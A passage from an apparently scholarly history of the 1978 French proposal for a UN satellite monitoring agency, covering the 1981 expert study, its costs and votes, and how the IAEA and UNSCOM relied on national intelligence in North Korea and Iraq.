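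Supporters had no good answer to Washington's concern about how the agency would make decisions. Spain suggested a small governing body with seats for the technologically advanced countries and rotating seats for each region, but this did not settle how the members would vote. Yugoslavia asked for the widest possible democratization of decision-making, which was close to what Washington feared. France's reply partly eased the problem for treaty monitoring, because the parties to each treaty would jointly specify how the agency's work related to it, leaving other members less to vote on. Someone would still have had to decide on investigations of suspected aggression. Egypt wanted the agency's charter to draw on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants and whose board can vote on whether a state has kept its commitments. Governments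 did sometimes accept such votes, then, but the IAEA's inspectors had no access to American or Soviet weapons sites.

The United States also expected disputes about compliance that the agency could not resolve. It thought even an agreed finding could do harm if it contradicted a government's conclusions from its own satellites. Washington argued that in either case the public would lose confidence that anyone could verify arms control, and that governments afraid of a politicized verdict might hesitate to enter agreements. Austria had considered much the same disagreement, between a satellite owner's analysts and the agency's, and saw it as a benefit. It wanted to leave the analysis to independent experts who took no political instructions.

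Such experts might keep politics out of the analysis, but they could not make an ambiguous image clear. Part of the American objection does not apply to the French design, which left states to judge compliance. However, readers of a report that counted thirty tank-sized objects in a forbidden strip would have little doubt about what to conclude. The stronger reply, which no supporter made, is that national monitoring also produces ambiguous evidence. The Vela flash occurred five months after Washington sent its objections, and American experts disagreed about what the American data showed.

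Access to data was a harder problem. Most members of the agency would not be parties to any particular treaty it monitored. In the invented case of Tavia and Ordan, perhaps a hundred countries outside their agreement on tanks could ask to see where Ordan's tanks are. The US government considered open access to sensitive data unacceptable. It thought members would struggle to agree on restrictions and would probably find them impossible to enforce.

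Romania's demand for publication would remove the enforcement problem, because published information cannot be leaked, but it would also allow the exposure that worried Washington. Spain and Portugal wanted protection against misuse but did not describe any. The written replies therefore do not answer this objection either.

The supporters did better on the question of interpreting satellite images. The United States pointed out that analysts need long experience and often rely on information from many other sources, to which the agency would have no access. An intercepted radio message, for instance, may show that a column of tanks is only on exercise. But several supporters had never meant satellites to work alone. Egypt wanted the agency to complement conventional methods of verification, and Sweden and Italy saw it as one part of a wider international verification body. Inspectors could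 resolve some doubts about an image but could not replace intercepted signals, which none of these governments suggested the United Nations should collect. Sweden itself asked the experts how far satellite information would be enough for a reliable picture.

The United States also objected that a satellite's design depends on what it has to observe. The agency would have to buy satellites for treaties that did not exist yet, whose terms and parties nobody could predict, and might spend heavily on the wrong satellites. Austria sensibly proposed examining which weapons and agreements suited verification by satellite before choosing the equipment. France likewise wanted the agency's equipment to grow with its tasks. This approach answers the objection for treaties already in force but not for future ones.

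The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a treaty comes before the satellites that monitor it. The superpowers already had reconnaissance satellites when they negotiated the ABM Treaty, and they wrote many of its limits to suit what those satellites could observe. Later negotiators could have fitted their treaties to the agency's satellites in the same way.

The United States also objected that a full agency, the third stage of the French plan, might cost as much as the entire United Nations budget once satellites, launches, processing and expert staff were included. It saw no justification for spending that much on uncertain benefits when human needs were so pressing. An agency without its own satellites, as planned for the first stage, would be cheaper but would depend on raw data that individual states selected. The United States argued that states would not hand over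 such data, because doing so could reveal what their satellites could do and help others to evade agreements.

Spain accepted the point about dependence but concluded the opposite, that the agency should own everything from launch pad to laboratory. No supporter gave a figure for the cost, and the American reply contains no calculation either, so the question went to the UN experts. France had already promised that owners would not have to reveal the full performance of their satellites, so they could have supplied blurred pictures. The fear that sharp pictures would teach a cheat what to hide is reasonable. But the United States was one of only two governments with such data in any quantity, so its prediction that states would withhold data was largely about what it would do itself.

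The United States argued that verification must fit each agreement and that "the parties to agreements themselves" could carry it out most effectively. Dorn presents Austria's complaint about exclusion as a direct response to this position, although Austria wrote four weeks later and did not mention it. The Dutch reply answers the American argument better because it concerns parties that cannot verify anything themselves.

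Both sides could cite in their support paragraph 31 of the document that the special session adopted by consensus in June 1978. Under that paragraph, the form of verification depends on the purposes, scope and nature of each agreement, as Washington wished. The paragraph also provides for parties to take part in verification "directly or through the United Nations system", which left room for an agency.

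### Monitoring without disarmament

Cuba was the only other government to reject the proposal in writing. Its position was close to the American one, though its reasons differed. It wanted each disarmament measure to have its own means of monitoring, acceptable to the parties to that measure. Cuba argued that monitoring should be directly linked to effective disarmament and should not become interference in a state's internal affairs. It thought a general agency met neither condition, and it expected the work of creating one to delay more effective measures. Cuba had faced the issue before, at the end of the 1962 missile crisis, when it refused to let the Red Cross oversee the dismantling of Soviet missile bases on its territory, although both superpowers had agreed to this.

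Dorn thinks that Cuba probably expressed the Soviet view as well. This guess is plausible because the Soviet Union had objected for years to what it called control without disarmament. Khrushchev had called Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial photography a "bald espionage plot". He argued that the West wanted to locate Soviet rockets and other targets so that it could choose the moment to attack. The objection has some merit. A state that keeps all its weapons while foreigners map them becomes easier to attack and gets nothing in return, whereas inspection under a disarmament treaty at least gives it evidence that the other side is also destroying its weapons. The Soviet Union gave a similar reason in 1982, when it moved from abstaining to voting against the French initiative. In Dorn's paraphrase, the agency would set up monitoring without any link to actual disarmament measures.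 The Soviet Union also still questioned the agency's legal nature.

By 1979 the fear of espionage had weakened considerably with regard to the United States, since American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for nearly two decades and an agency would have given Washington little new information. China, which had voted for the study, might have learned a great deal from such an agency.

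France's reply partly answered Cuba's complaint. The agency's first function, monitoring treaties, presupposed a disarmament agreement and so would have met Cuba's condition. The second, investigating specific situations, did not require one. Spain valued the second function for that reason, because satellites could warn of an attack by one state on another whatever treaties they had signed. In its 1979 reply, France mentioned only requests from the Security Council, which the Soviet Union could have vetoed, and left out the requests from individual states that its memorandum had allowed.

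The supporters also disagreed with Cuba about what was holding disarmament back. Spain wrote that a lack of effective monitoring had in many cases kept agreements from being successfully concluded, and the Central African Empire expected no true disarmament until a world authority existed to monitor it. Turkey observed more cautiously that arms control had come about where states could agree on verification. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union fit Turkey's view, because they came after both countries had satellites and tolerated each other's. They support Spain's view less, because the two countries themselves did the monitoring that made the agreements possible.

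## The United Nations expert study of 1981 and the end of the proposal

In 1979 the Secretary-General appointed a group of government experts to study the technical, legal and financial implications of the French proposal. Its chairman, Hubert Bortzmeyer, was a technical adviser at the French space agency CNES. According to Dorn, the other twelve members came from Argentina, Austria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Italy, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Tunisia, Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) and Yugoslavia. The group had no American or Soviet member, though R. Perry of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, advised it on verification in a personal capacity.

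None of the thirteen countries represented in the group owned a reconnaissance satellite, and at least nine of their governments had backed the idea in their written replies of 1979. Canada and the United Kingdom, which had raised most of the awkward questions, had no member in the group, although the legal consultant, Ivan Vlasic, was Canadian. The experts' unanimity is therefore less impressive than it looks. They also had to rely on published sources for the performance of military satellites, and none of them could say which images the United States or the Soviet Union might share.

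The group met twice in Geneva in 1979 and adopted preliminary conclusions, which the United Nations issued that October. The group judged a gradual start technically feasible but left most legal and all financial questions for a longer study. The General Assembly ordered that study in December 1979, by 124 votes to none, with both superpowers again among the 11 abstentions. The experts held three more sessions in 1980, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, and delivered their report in June 1981. The United Nations published it on 6 August as the 120-page *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981).

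### Two kinds of image

The experts had concluded in 1979 that the agency would need two kinds of image. Analysts could use area-surveillance images, with a ground resolution of about 3 to 5 metres, to detect large weapon systems and facilities. They could use close-look images, with a resolution of about 0.5 metres, to describe most types of weapon fairly accurately.

Taking only sharp images would have produced far too much data. An image of a square of land 100 kilometres on each side has about 400 million pixels at a resolution of 5 metres and 40 billion at 0.5 metres. A very sharp camera also tends to cover only a narrow strip on each pass. It makes more sense to search with coarse images and then take sharp ones of whatever looks suspicious.

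A later Canadian study, which Dorn summarises, shows how much more an analyst can see as resolution improves. At a resolution of 2 metres, an analyst can detect a tank four metres wide. At 1 metre, the analyst can tell whether the vehicle has tracks or wheels, at 0.5 metres recognise it, and at 25 centimetres identify it, along with anyone sitting on top.

These thresholds determined what the agency could do without the superpowers. In 1979 the experts expected civilian satellites to approach area-surveillance quality soon, but only a few national systems had manoeuvrable close-look satellites. The agency might have discovered a new military base from civilian images, but to identify the weapons there it would have needed American or Soviet pictures or a satellite of its own.

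### Treaties and crises

In their preliminary conclusions, the experts ruled out verifying the Seabed Treaty by satellite on technical grounds. They thought satellites alone could not fully verify the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (under which most states renounce nuclear weapons) or the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco (which bans them from Latin America). The agency would have had to work with other bodies, such as the IAEA with its nuclear inspectors. The experts agreed that, within those limits, satellite data could give essential and timely information about possible violations.

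According to Doyle (1998), in *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources*, the final report identifies nine agreements from 1925 to 1977 that an agency could support. Judging by the dates, the list runs from the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, to the convention against modifying the environment for military purposes. Satellite cameras would have been little help in verifying compliance with either.

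Ushioda (1992), in *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law*, assessed each treaty herself. She considers satellite monitoring feasible without serious reservations for 7 of the 15 multilateral agreements and drafts she examines, and for all 6 of those between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that already had the satellites.

Crisis monitoring looked more promising as a service to everyone else. The experts thought that, under favourable conditions, close-look satellites could detect changes in the strength of land forces, identify surface ships, and show how many aircraft of each type were at an air base. Analysts would often need other information before drawing firm conclusions, and they would need the pictures quickly. Speed would depend on how many satellites the agency had, where they were, and whether they could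 change orbit. The experts rightly added the agency's decision-making procedures, because debate in a governing body could delay imaging even when a satellite was in position.

### What the law allowed

The legal questions were the easiest part of the study. The experts concluded that nothing in general international law, including space law, would prohibit an intergovernmental organisation from monitoring by satellite. By 1981 few states contested the legality of observation from space, and the Outer Space Treaty provides for activities by international organisations. It was harder to show that the agency could act under particular treaties drafted before it was proposed. Ushioda follows this part of the report closely. She wrote her doctoral thesis under Vlasic and favours the agency, so her account is well informed but not neutral.

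France had wanted the agency to monitor a treaty only after all its parties agreed. For some treaties, the experts proposed avoiding this requirement by letting any party use the agency as if it were that party's own national technical means (NTM). The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, in effect left verification to each party's own equipment. Most parties had none, so the experts argued that each should be free to use the agency instead. One government could then have asked for help without the consent of the hundred or so others.

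The device is clever, but a government under suspicion could have objected that a satellite shared by the whole membership was not "national" in any ordinary sense. It also did not work for every treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves verification to the IAEA, which would have had to make its own arrangement with the agency. The Seabed Treaty did not need the device because it already allowed for United Nations procedures. That treaty suited the agency better legally than any other, but satellites could not detect what it prohibited.

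The consent of the observed state remained a problem. Ushioda explains that a member could give general consent to observation, preferably in the agency's founding treaty. Otherwise the agency would need a special agreement with that state, as it always would with a non-member. If Tavia and Ordan, the invented neighbours with a tank-free border, had both joined on those terms, Ordan could not have refused observation once a crisis began. But a government that expected to be in Ordan's position could have declined to join.

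The experts would also have let both the Security Council and the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, request investigations. Vlasic's draft had let the agency start investigations itself, at least in areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas, but the final report left out that power.

The experts disagreed with France about the agency's status. They thought its work went too far beyond economic and social matters for a specialised agency, the form France preferred. A subsidiary body of the Security Council would have been exposed to the veto. A subsidiary body of the General Assembly would normally rest only on a resolution, which they considered inappropriate for an organisation that affected the security of states. They saw no merit in an agency with no formal link to the United Nations. Ushioda infers that they favoured the model of the IAEA, which has its own founding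 treaty and reports to the Assembly. This model was probably the best for the agency's independence, but it required governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

In 1979 the experts asked for careful study of how to distinguish sensitive from non-sensitive data, and they suggested that governments might become less sensitive once many of them had satellites. The 1981 study still left the details of the rules for releasing data to future negotiations, so it did not answer the American objection that members would never agree on access to the pictures, or keep to an agreement if they made one.

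In October 1982, 25 scientists met at Versailles under Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with arms control. They proposed that whoever operated the satellites should offer the observed state the same data as the state that had requested them. Anyone obtaining data would also have to tell the Secretary-General what they had requested. These rules were sensible because they would have stopped members from secretly spying on their neighbours, but they would also have revealed to a cheating state which sites were under suspicion.

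In 1986 the General Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing that rejected the idea of asking a country before passing on images of it, though the country has a right to obtain the data at reasonable cost. One of the experts, Sune Danielsson of Sweden, thought the principles supported the group's legal reasoning. The support is limited, because the principles define remote sensing as observation for natural resources, land use and the environment, which leaves out missiles and tanks.

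### What it would have cost

Dorn reports the experts' estimates in 1980 prices. They were approximate, because nobody had designed the system.

| Stage | Setting up | Running |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre for interpreting images | About $8 million | $25–30 million a year, plus the price of any images |
| 2. Ground stations | $6–8 million each, or $60–80 million for ten | About $2 million a year, apparently for each station |
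| 3. Satellites | $300–400 million for one, about $1 billion for three | No separate figure |

The experts also estimated that a single close-look satellite, together with research and all the technical facilities, would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, or $150 million a year. The United States had warned in 1979 that a full agency might cost as much as the entire United Nations budget, which for 1980–81 was about $1.3 billion, or $650 million a year. The experts' annual figure was less than a quarter of that, so the American estimate could be right only for a much larger fleet. But one satellite would have been of limited use in a crisis, since it might not pass over the right place for a day or more. An agency that governments found useful would therefore probably have cost more than the experts' minimum.

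In their conclusions the experts used a more favourable comparison, writing that even in its most expensive stage the agency would cost "well under 1 per cent" of the world's yearly spending on armaments. They could have claimed a much smaller share. An American supporter whom Dorn cites put world military spending between the special sessions of 1978 and 1982 at more than $1.6 trillion, or about $400 billion a year, and $150 million is less than a twentieth of 1 per cent of the yearly figure. But the comparison is of limited use because no government had offered to take the money from its defence budget. Compared with what members paid to the United Nations, even a one-satellite agency was a very large new expense.

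### The votes of 1982 and the reply of 1983

The experts had timed their report for the Assembly's second special session on disarmament, in June and July 1982. The agency was on the provisional agenda, but delegates hardly discussed it and postponed the report until the regular autumn session. The Netherlands, which had made one of the better arguments for the agency in 1979, now had second thoughts. Dorn quotes its warning that in the short term the plan could "give rise to serious political and practical problems, including financial ones". It also doubted that all nations would accept such indiscriminate collection of information. A Canadian parliamentary committee had urged its government to support and join the agency, but the Canadian delegation did not raise the proposal. In August the superpowers apparently blocked discussion at a United Nations conference on outer space in Vienna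 as well.

France kept the proposal under consideration with a resolution that the General Assembly adopted on 9 December 1982 by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against it, while the United States and Cuba abstained. The 126 governments in favour asked the Secretary-General only to publish the experts' report, which went on sale in 1983 as publication E.83.IX.3, and to explain how to carry out its institutional conclusions.

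The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, replied on 5 October 1983 to the Assembly's request for advice on how to proceed. According to Ushioda, he said that the Assembly would have to "decide upon a process and a legal framework" for creating the agency. He expected the participating states to negotiate most of the institutional questions among themselves. He was right to leave the decision to the Assembly, because only governments can conclude a treaty. In 1979 Spain had suggested holding a diplomatic conference if the experts found the agency feasible, but nobody called one.

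Governments continued to praise the idea. Argentina, West Germany and Australia did so at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1985, and others followed over the next three years. Dorn observed in 1987 that the proposal still lacked a sponsor to take the next step.

### Smaller agencies and a Soviet change of mind

Some supporters wanted to begin with a single region. At a seminar in Tokyo, 22 participants from 13 countries suggested that a regional agency could come first and grow into a global one. Europe was the usual candidate because it already had organisations for joint space projects. Researchers at Sweden's National Defence Research Institute considered a European centre that would collect and distribute images, at first from American or Soviet satellites, for each country to interpret itself. France had wanted common analysts from the start. The Swedish version avoided disputes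 over the content of a common report, but it would have done little for countries without trained analysts. In 1991 the nine members of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, decided to open a centre to interpret images for them jointly.

Canada narrowed the purpose instead. Its PAXSAT studies, which Spar Aerospace carried out for the Department of External Affairs, assumed that states would first conclude a multilateral treaty and then create a satellite system to verify it. The parties to the treaty would give the system its authority. The system would not monitor crises or agreements between the superpowers, and it would use only technology that countries other than the superpowers possessed.

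PAXSAT A, which Spar completed in 1985, was a satellite for inspecting other satellites in case a government broke a ban on weapons in space. The designers reasoned that because launches are so expensive, engineers build each spacecraft to fit its task, so its orbit, antennas and openings reveal its function. PAXSAT A would approach a suspicious object within 90 days, examine it with cameras and radio receivers, and measure its heat. Chasing other satellites takes a lot of fuel, which made up 3,000 of the spacecraft's nearly 4,500 kilograms. PAXSAT B, from 1986, was to observe Europe daily and tell apart the military divisions and armoured vehicles of the two alliances.

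The Canadian approach dealt with consent, because a state would accept the satellite when it accepted the treaty. But nothing could happen until there was a treaty, and states never agreed on a general ban on weapons in space. The European treaty came in 1990, and its parties relied on inspectors and on the satellites that the superpowers already had.

The Soviet Union meanwhile reversed its position. In 1985 it proposed a World Space Organization that would combine civilian space projects with some monitoring. In March 1988 it proposed an inspectorate that would check every spacecraft for weapons before launch. Then in June 1988, at the third special session on disarmament, it joined Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia in proposing an international space monitoring agency "in pursuance of the idea put forward by France". It offered to consider launching the agency's satellites on Soviet rockets.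 In a fuller paper for the Conference on Disarmament, Soviet diplomats added that the agency's reports would contain only facts and no accusations.

At the same session, France proposed a Satellite Image Processing Agency, which would collect and interpret images from existing civilian satellites and train analysts. This was only the first stage of the 1978 plan, without the military images. Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked for a study of a similar centre, which they hoped would later grow into a disarmament agency like the IAEA. The session ended without an agreed final document, and none of the three proposals went any further.

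In 1988, according to a later United Nations document, the General Assembly asked for a group of experts to examine the organisation's role in verification as a whole, and they reported in 1990. In 1993 the Assembly ordered a follow-up, which United Nations (1995) presents. The subject had widened from satellites to "verification in all its aspects", and governments did not create a satellite agency after either study. The proposal still appeared in another United Nations study, on confidence-building in space, alongside the two PAXSAT designs.

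### Why nobody built it

Doyle thinks that cost most likely defeated the proposal, which is plausible for the third stage. France cut back its national reconnaissance satellite programme, Samro, in 1982, the same year it asked the Assembly to move ahead with the agency. Since it hesitated to pay for its own satellite, it was unlikely to pay for much of a shared system. But cost cannot explain why governments never opened the first stage's interpretation centre, at $8 million and then $25–30 million a year. The nine countries of the Western European Union committed about $43 million to the first three years of their own centre, so a hundred countries could have found twice as much. Doyle's summary of the experts' three stages also omits the satellites, which were by far the largest expense.

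The first stage failed mainly because it depended on satellite images held by the United States and the Soviet Union. Stansfield Turner, director of the CIA when Washington rejected the proposal, later decided that the American position had been a mistake. Dorn quotes his explanation: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather". This is unusually good evidence of a motive that the United States did not give among the objections it sent to the Secretary-General in 1979. Western governments had been interested in sharing images until they had some of their own. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, before either side had a working reconnaissance satellite, they proposed an inspection satellite under the United Nations, with a resolution of 5 metres.

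Superpower opposition is also only a partial explanation. It could not have stopped other states from building satellites, and by 1988 the Soviet Union was offering rockets. Asked at a 1986 workshop why there was still no agency, Ron Cleminson, a Canadian official who worked on PAXSAT, cited the cost of satellites and ground operations, the sensitive question of who should receive the data, and the superpowers' refusal to co-operate.

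He might have added that the agency would have had too little to do. The IAEA already verified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, satellites were poorly suited to several of the other multilateral treaties, and the United States and the Soviet Union would not let anyone else monitor their bilateral ones. That left crisis monitoring, which Ushioda expects governments to resist more strongly than treaty monitoring. The case for funding satellites to verify a treaty was therefore weak until 1990, when the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe made it much stronger. But most of that treaty's members were allied with a superpower and had the right to send inspectors.

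The agency also lacked strong support, though many governments voted for it. Over four years of voting, the number in favour rose from 121 to 126, but none of them made the agency a priority. France came closest, but President Giscard d'Estaing lost office in May 1981, a month before the experts finished. His successor, François Mitterrand, continued to sponsor the proposal at the United Nations. In 1984 he put forward a more ambitious idea of his own, a European space community that would strengthen Europe's defence and might launch a manned station for surveillance. It is hard to know whether Giscard would have pushed harder for the agency, but some government had to call a conference and promise the first money, and France, the obvious candidate, was turning towards Europe.

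Commercial imagery came too late to explain the standstill of 1983. The French SPOT satellite went into orbit in 1986, and its pictures were on general sale by the time Dorn wrote in 1987. Commercial imagery probably does help explain why later attempts to revive the agency failed. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, argued for a new version that would use both military and civilian satellites to help settle regional disputes after the Cold War. By then a government with no satellites could already buy a picture of its neighbour without the neighbour's consent or a vote at the United Nations. Such pictures were still much less detailed than the close-look images that the experts had thought necessary for identifying weapons. Images with a resolution of half a metre came on the market only after 2007, when an American company launched WorldView-1 under a licence from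 the United States government.

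## Inspection agencies that depended on intelligence from member states

In the 1990s the IAEA in North Korea and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq had no satellites of their own and worked from images and other intelligence that governments chose to give them. France had planned a similar arrangement for the first stage of the satellite agency it proposed. Both the IAEA and UNSCOM also had inspectors, who could sometimes check on the ground what the overhead images showed.

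The IAEA had only recently decided to use such help. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was routinely visiting its declared sites. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, then asked its Board of Governors to approve the use of information from national sources. Wilson, Australia's representative on the Board at the time, writes in the memoir *Safeguards and the IAEA Board of Governors* that some governments and academics feared the agency would become too dependent on Washington. The Board approved the proposal but refused to pay for more staff to collect and assess intelligence. This was a false economy, because an agency that cannot gather its own intelligence badly needs staff who can assess what others provide.

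### The samples from Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA entered into force only in April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear materials and plants. It also showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korean officials said technicians at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had extracted the plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Extraction, or reprocessing, means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste.

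Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match, but these samples did not. In a statement to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published, Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves somewhere.

Separated plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so the amount of americium in the samples also showed roughly how long ago the plutonium had been separated. The agency concluded from traces of decaying elements that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Project Is Seen as Threat*, an April 1993 article in The Christian Science Monitor.

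North Korea had allowed this sampling with little objection because it did not know how much the IAEA could now learn from a smear, according to Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector at the agency in those years. He told PNNL, an American government laboratory, in its interview series *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the agency had acquired much better methods of analysis through its work in Iraq.

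The samples could not show how much undeclared plutonium there was. Blix said it might be grams or kilograms. Wilson recalls estimates as high as 20 or 40 kilograms, at a time when the agency thought a weapon needed about 8.

### American pictures of a buried waste site

If North Korea had separated more plutonium, it also had more waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix put the volume of waste at about 200 cubic metres for every kilogram of plutonium. Enough plutonium for one weapon would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, enough to fill about two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool.

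The clues to where the waste might be came from outside. Blix spoke only of "a third party", but Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history, names the United States as the supplier of the satellite images. (DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name.)

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two suspected sites. The officials became convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work and stopped pursuing it. The other looked like a one-storey building under military control, with some military equipment inside. American images from different phases of its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Further images, from the autumn of 1992, showed another site at Yongbyon with the layout of a waste store. It was being covered with earth,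 the road to it had been erased, and trees and shrubs had been planted.

The agency could check some of this itself. Its officials had been inside the building and knew what was visible from the ground. The layout of the buried site also closely resembled that of a waste store at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, which IAEA inspectors knew well. According to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), the Soviet Union had helped countries that bought its research reactors build waste sites of a similar design.

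But the agency could see only the pictures it had received. If Washington had owned another image that pointed to an innocent use for the lower storey, it could have withheld that image without the agency knowing. A satellite of the agency's own would not have helped much by then, because the most telling pictures were taken before the landscaping. The agency needed older pictures for comparison, as Canada had warned in 1979, and the United States had them.

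### The demand for a special inspection

Blix first asked informally for visits and samples. When North Korea refused, he made a formal request on 9 February 1993 for a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed if the information from North Korea was "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. The agency had never used this power against an undeclared site.

The Board met in closed session later that month. Agency staff explained the mismatched samples and then showed the satellite images. Perricos recalls that members followed the waste area from picture to picture as it disappeared under earth and trees. According to him, no earlier Board had seen such a presentation about a single state.

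On 25 February, the Board decided without a vote that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent". Under Article 18 of the safeguards agreement, this decision allowed the Board to call on North Korea to act without delay, even while the two sides were still in dispute. Blix was to report back within a month. (Fischer writes that North Korea was given three months, but the resolution contains no such deadline.) North Korea rejected the demand and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

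The Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused access, and the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The Board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or that the buildings contained waste. Blix kept to this position that November, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that his agency "has not asserted" any diversion (Los Angeles Times, 1993). This was wise, because a government could support the finding without trusting an American picture.

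It was also an improvement on the consent rule in the French plan of 1978. North Korea had accepted the possibility of special inspections when it signed its safeguards agreement, so its refusal was itself a violation.

### North Korea's attack on the source

In January 1993 North Korea told visiting IAEA officials that the two sites were military and that the agency should not use information from a third party. The officials replied that the agency's own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

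The North Korean government's statement of 12 March, which appears in an annex to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), was much harsher. The government accused the United States, "a belligerent party", of fabricating the intelligence, and argued that an inspection would legitimize American espionage. It said that if North Korea opened one military site, Washington would soon demand another. It also complained that the IAEA had ignored North Korea's demand for an inspection of American nuclear bases in South Korea.

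North Korea's charge of fabrication was weak, because it did not explain the samples and North Korea could have settled the question by letting inspectors dig. Its fear of exposing military sites was more reasonable, since the Korean War had ended only in an armistice and the American government considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994. According to Wilson, some member states already felt that the West was using the agency to pressure a small Asian country. Even if the American images were accurate, they must have strengthened that feeling.

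In May 1993 the Security Council did no more than "invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. A year later North Korea unloaded its reactor fuel so hastily that analysts could no longer reconstruct how much plutonium it had made. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 delayed inspection of the two sites by at least five years. Inspectors never got samples from either, and in 2023 analysts at 38 North were still studying the buried one in satellite images. Fischer considers the case a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence. It did set a precedent for using such intelligence, but nobody ever checked the American interpretation on the ground.

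### Supplied intelligence in Iraq

Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had to give inspectors the access that North Korea refused, letting them inspect almost anywhere. Under the terms that ended the war, the Security Council created UNSCOM to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

UNSCOM's inspectors had little equipment of their own. Governments lent most of the experts, and until Germany provided transport aircraft in August 1991, the United Nations flew its teams in a barely airworthy plane leased from the Romanian national airline. That same month, the United States began flying a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq for UNSCOM. UNSCOM could request pictures of particular places, which the IAEA could not do over Yongbyon, but American crews flew the aircraft and the US government also saw the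 pictures. Several governments also gave UNSCOM intelligence reports, which it used to choose sites to inspect, including sites for the IAEA's nuclear teams.

The arrangement produced results within weeks. In June 1991 American satellite images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. Inspectors followed the equipment to a military base near Fallujah and photographed trucks carrying it away while guards fired over the inspectors' heads. The discs were parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets, and Iraq soon admitted to a programme to build them. In September inspectors acting on intelligence found documents about nuclear weapons work in a building in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days, trying to get the papers back.

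Once inspectors had photographed the calutrons, it no longer mattered that the tip had come from the United States. If the tip had been false, they would have found an ordinary army base and trusted the next tip less.

The great powers had not always been so helpful. Wilson points out that in the 1980s several of them preferred Iraq to Iran during the war between the two, and that exporters sold Iraq equipment it could use for weapons. The IAEA apparently received no warning about the secret programme in those years. Wilson thinks national intelligence services had simply missed it, and he may be right. But he questions whether a special inspection would have had enough support even if the agency had raised doubts.

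### From watching to eavesdropping

Iraq learned to move what it was hiding before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM eavesdropped on the Iraqi security forces that arranged the concealment. The operation began in February 1996 and ran from the commission's headquarters in Baghdad, according to unnamed sources in a newspaper report republished by the Global Policy Forum. International inspectors operated it, and the United States supplied commercial scanners and U-2 photographs.

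By then UNSCOM resembled an intelligence service. Ira Jacobs, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, titled a 1999 paper *UNSCOM: A United Nations Intelligence Organization*. But a real intelligence service controls its own equipment and decides who sees the intelligence it produces. UNSCOM depended on governments for both, and at least one of those governments also wanted to overthrow Iraqi president Saddam Hussein.

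In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy for itself. Officials anonymously confirmed part of this. According to a summary of their Washington Post account by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the United States gave the intercepts that concerned weapons to the head of UNSCOM, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material it had obtained while helping the commission. The officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime. Their explanation is plausible as far as it goes, but it also means that the United States decided which intercepts the inspectors needed.

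Governments had used intelligence officers as inspectors. WSWS (1999), a socialist website hostile to American policy, reported that David Kay, a former chief nuclear inspector, had told USA Today that he personally took the first British and French intelligence officers into Iraq. Few other people knew how to find hidden weapons, so the practice was not scandalous in itself, but it made later denials harder to believe.

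The more serious charge was that the United States had run a second operation without the commission's knowledge. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams. The reporter, Barton Gellman, wrote that CIA employees had operated UNSCOM's remote cameras and that he was withholding their names at the government's request. Such a request is hard to explain if the story was false, though it is not a public admission. Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM until 1997, denied any knowledge of the second operation. Butler would not comment on it, but a spokesman denied that Butler had known.

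According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), Butler had told reporters in January, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" He also said that the commission had never done intelligence work for any member state. He may have believed this, because the United States could have exploited UNSCOM's access without his help.

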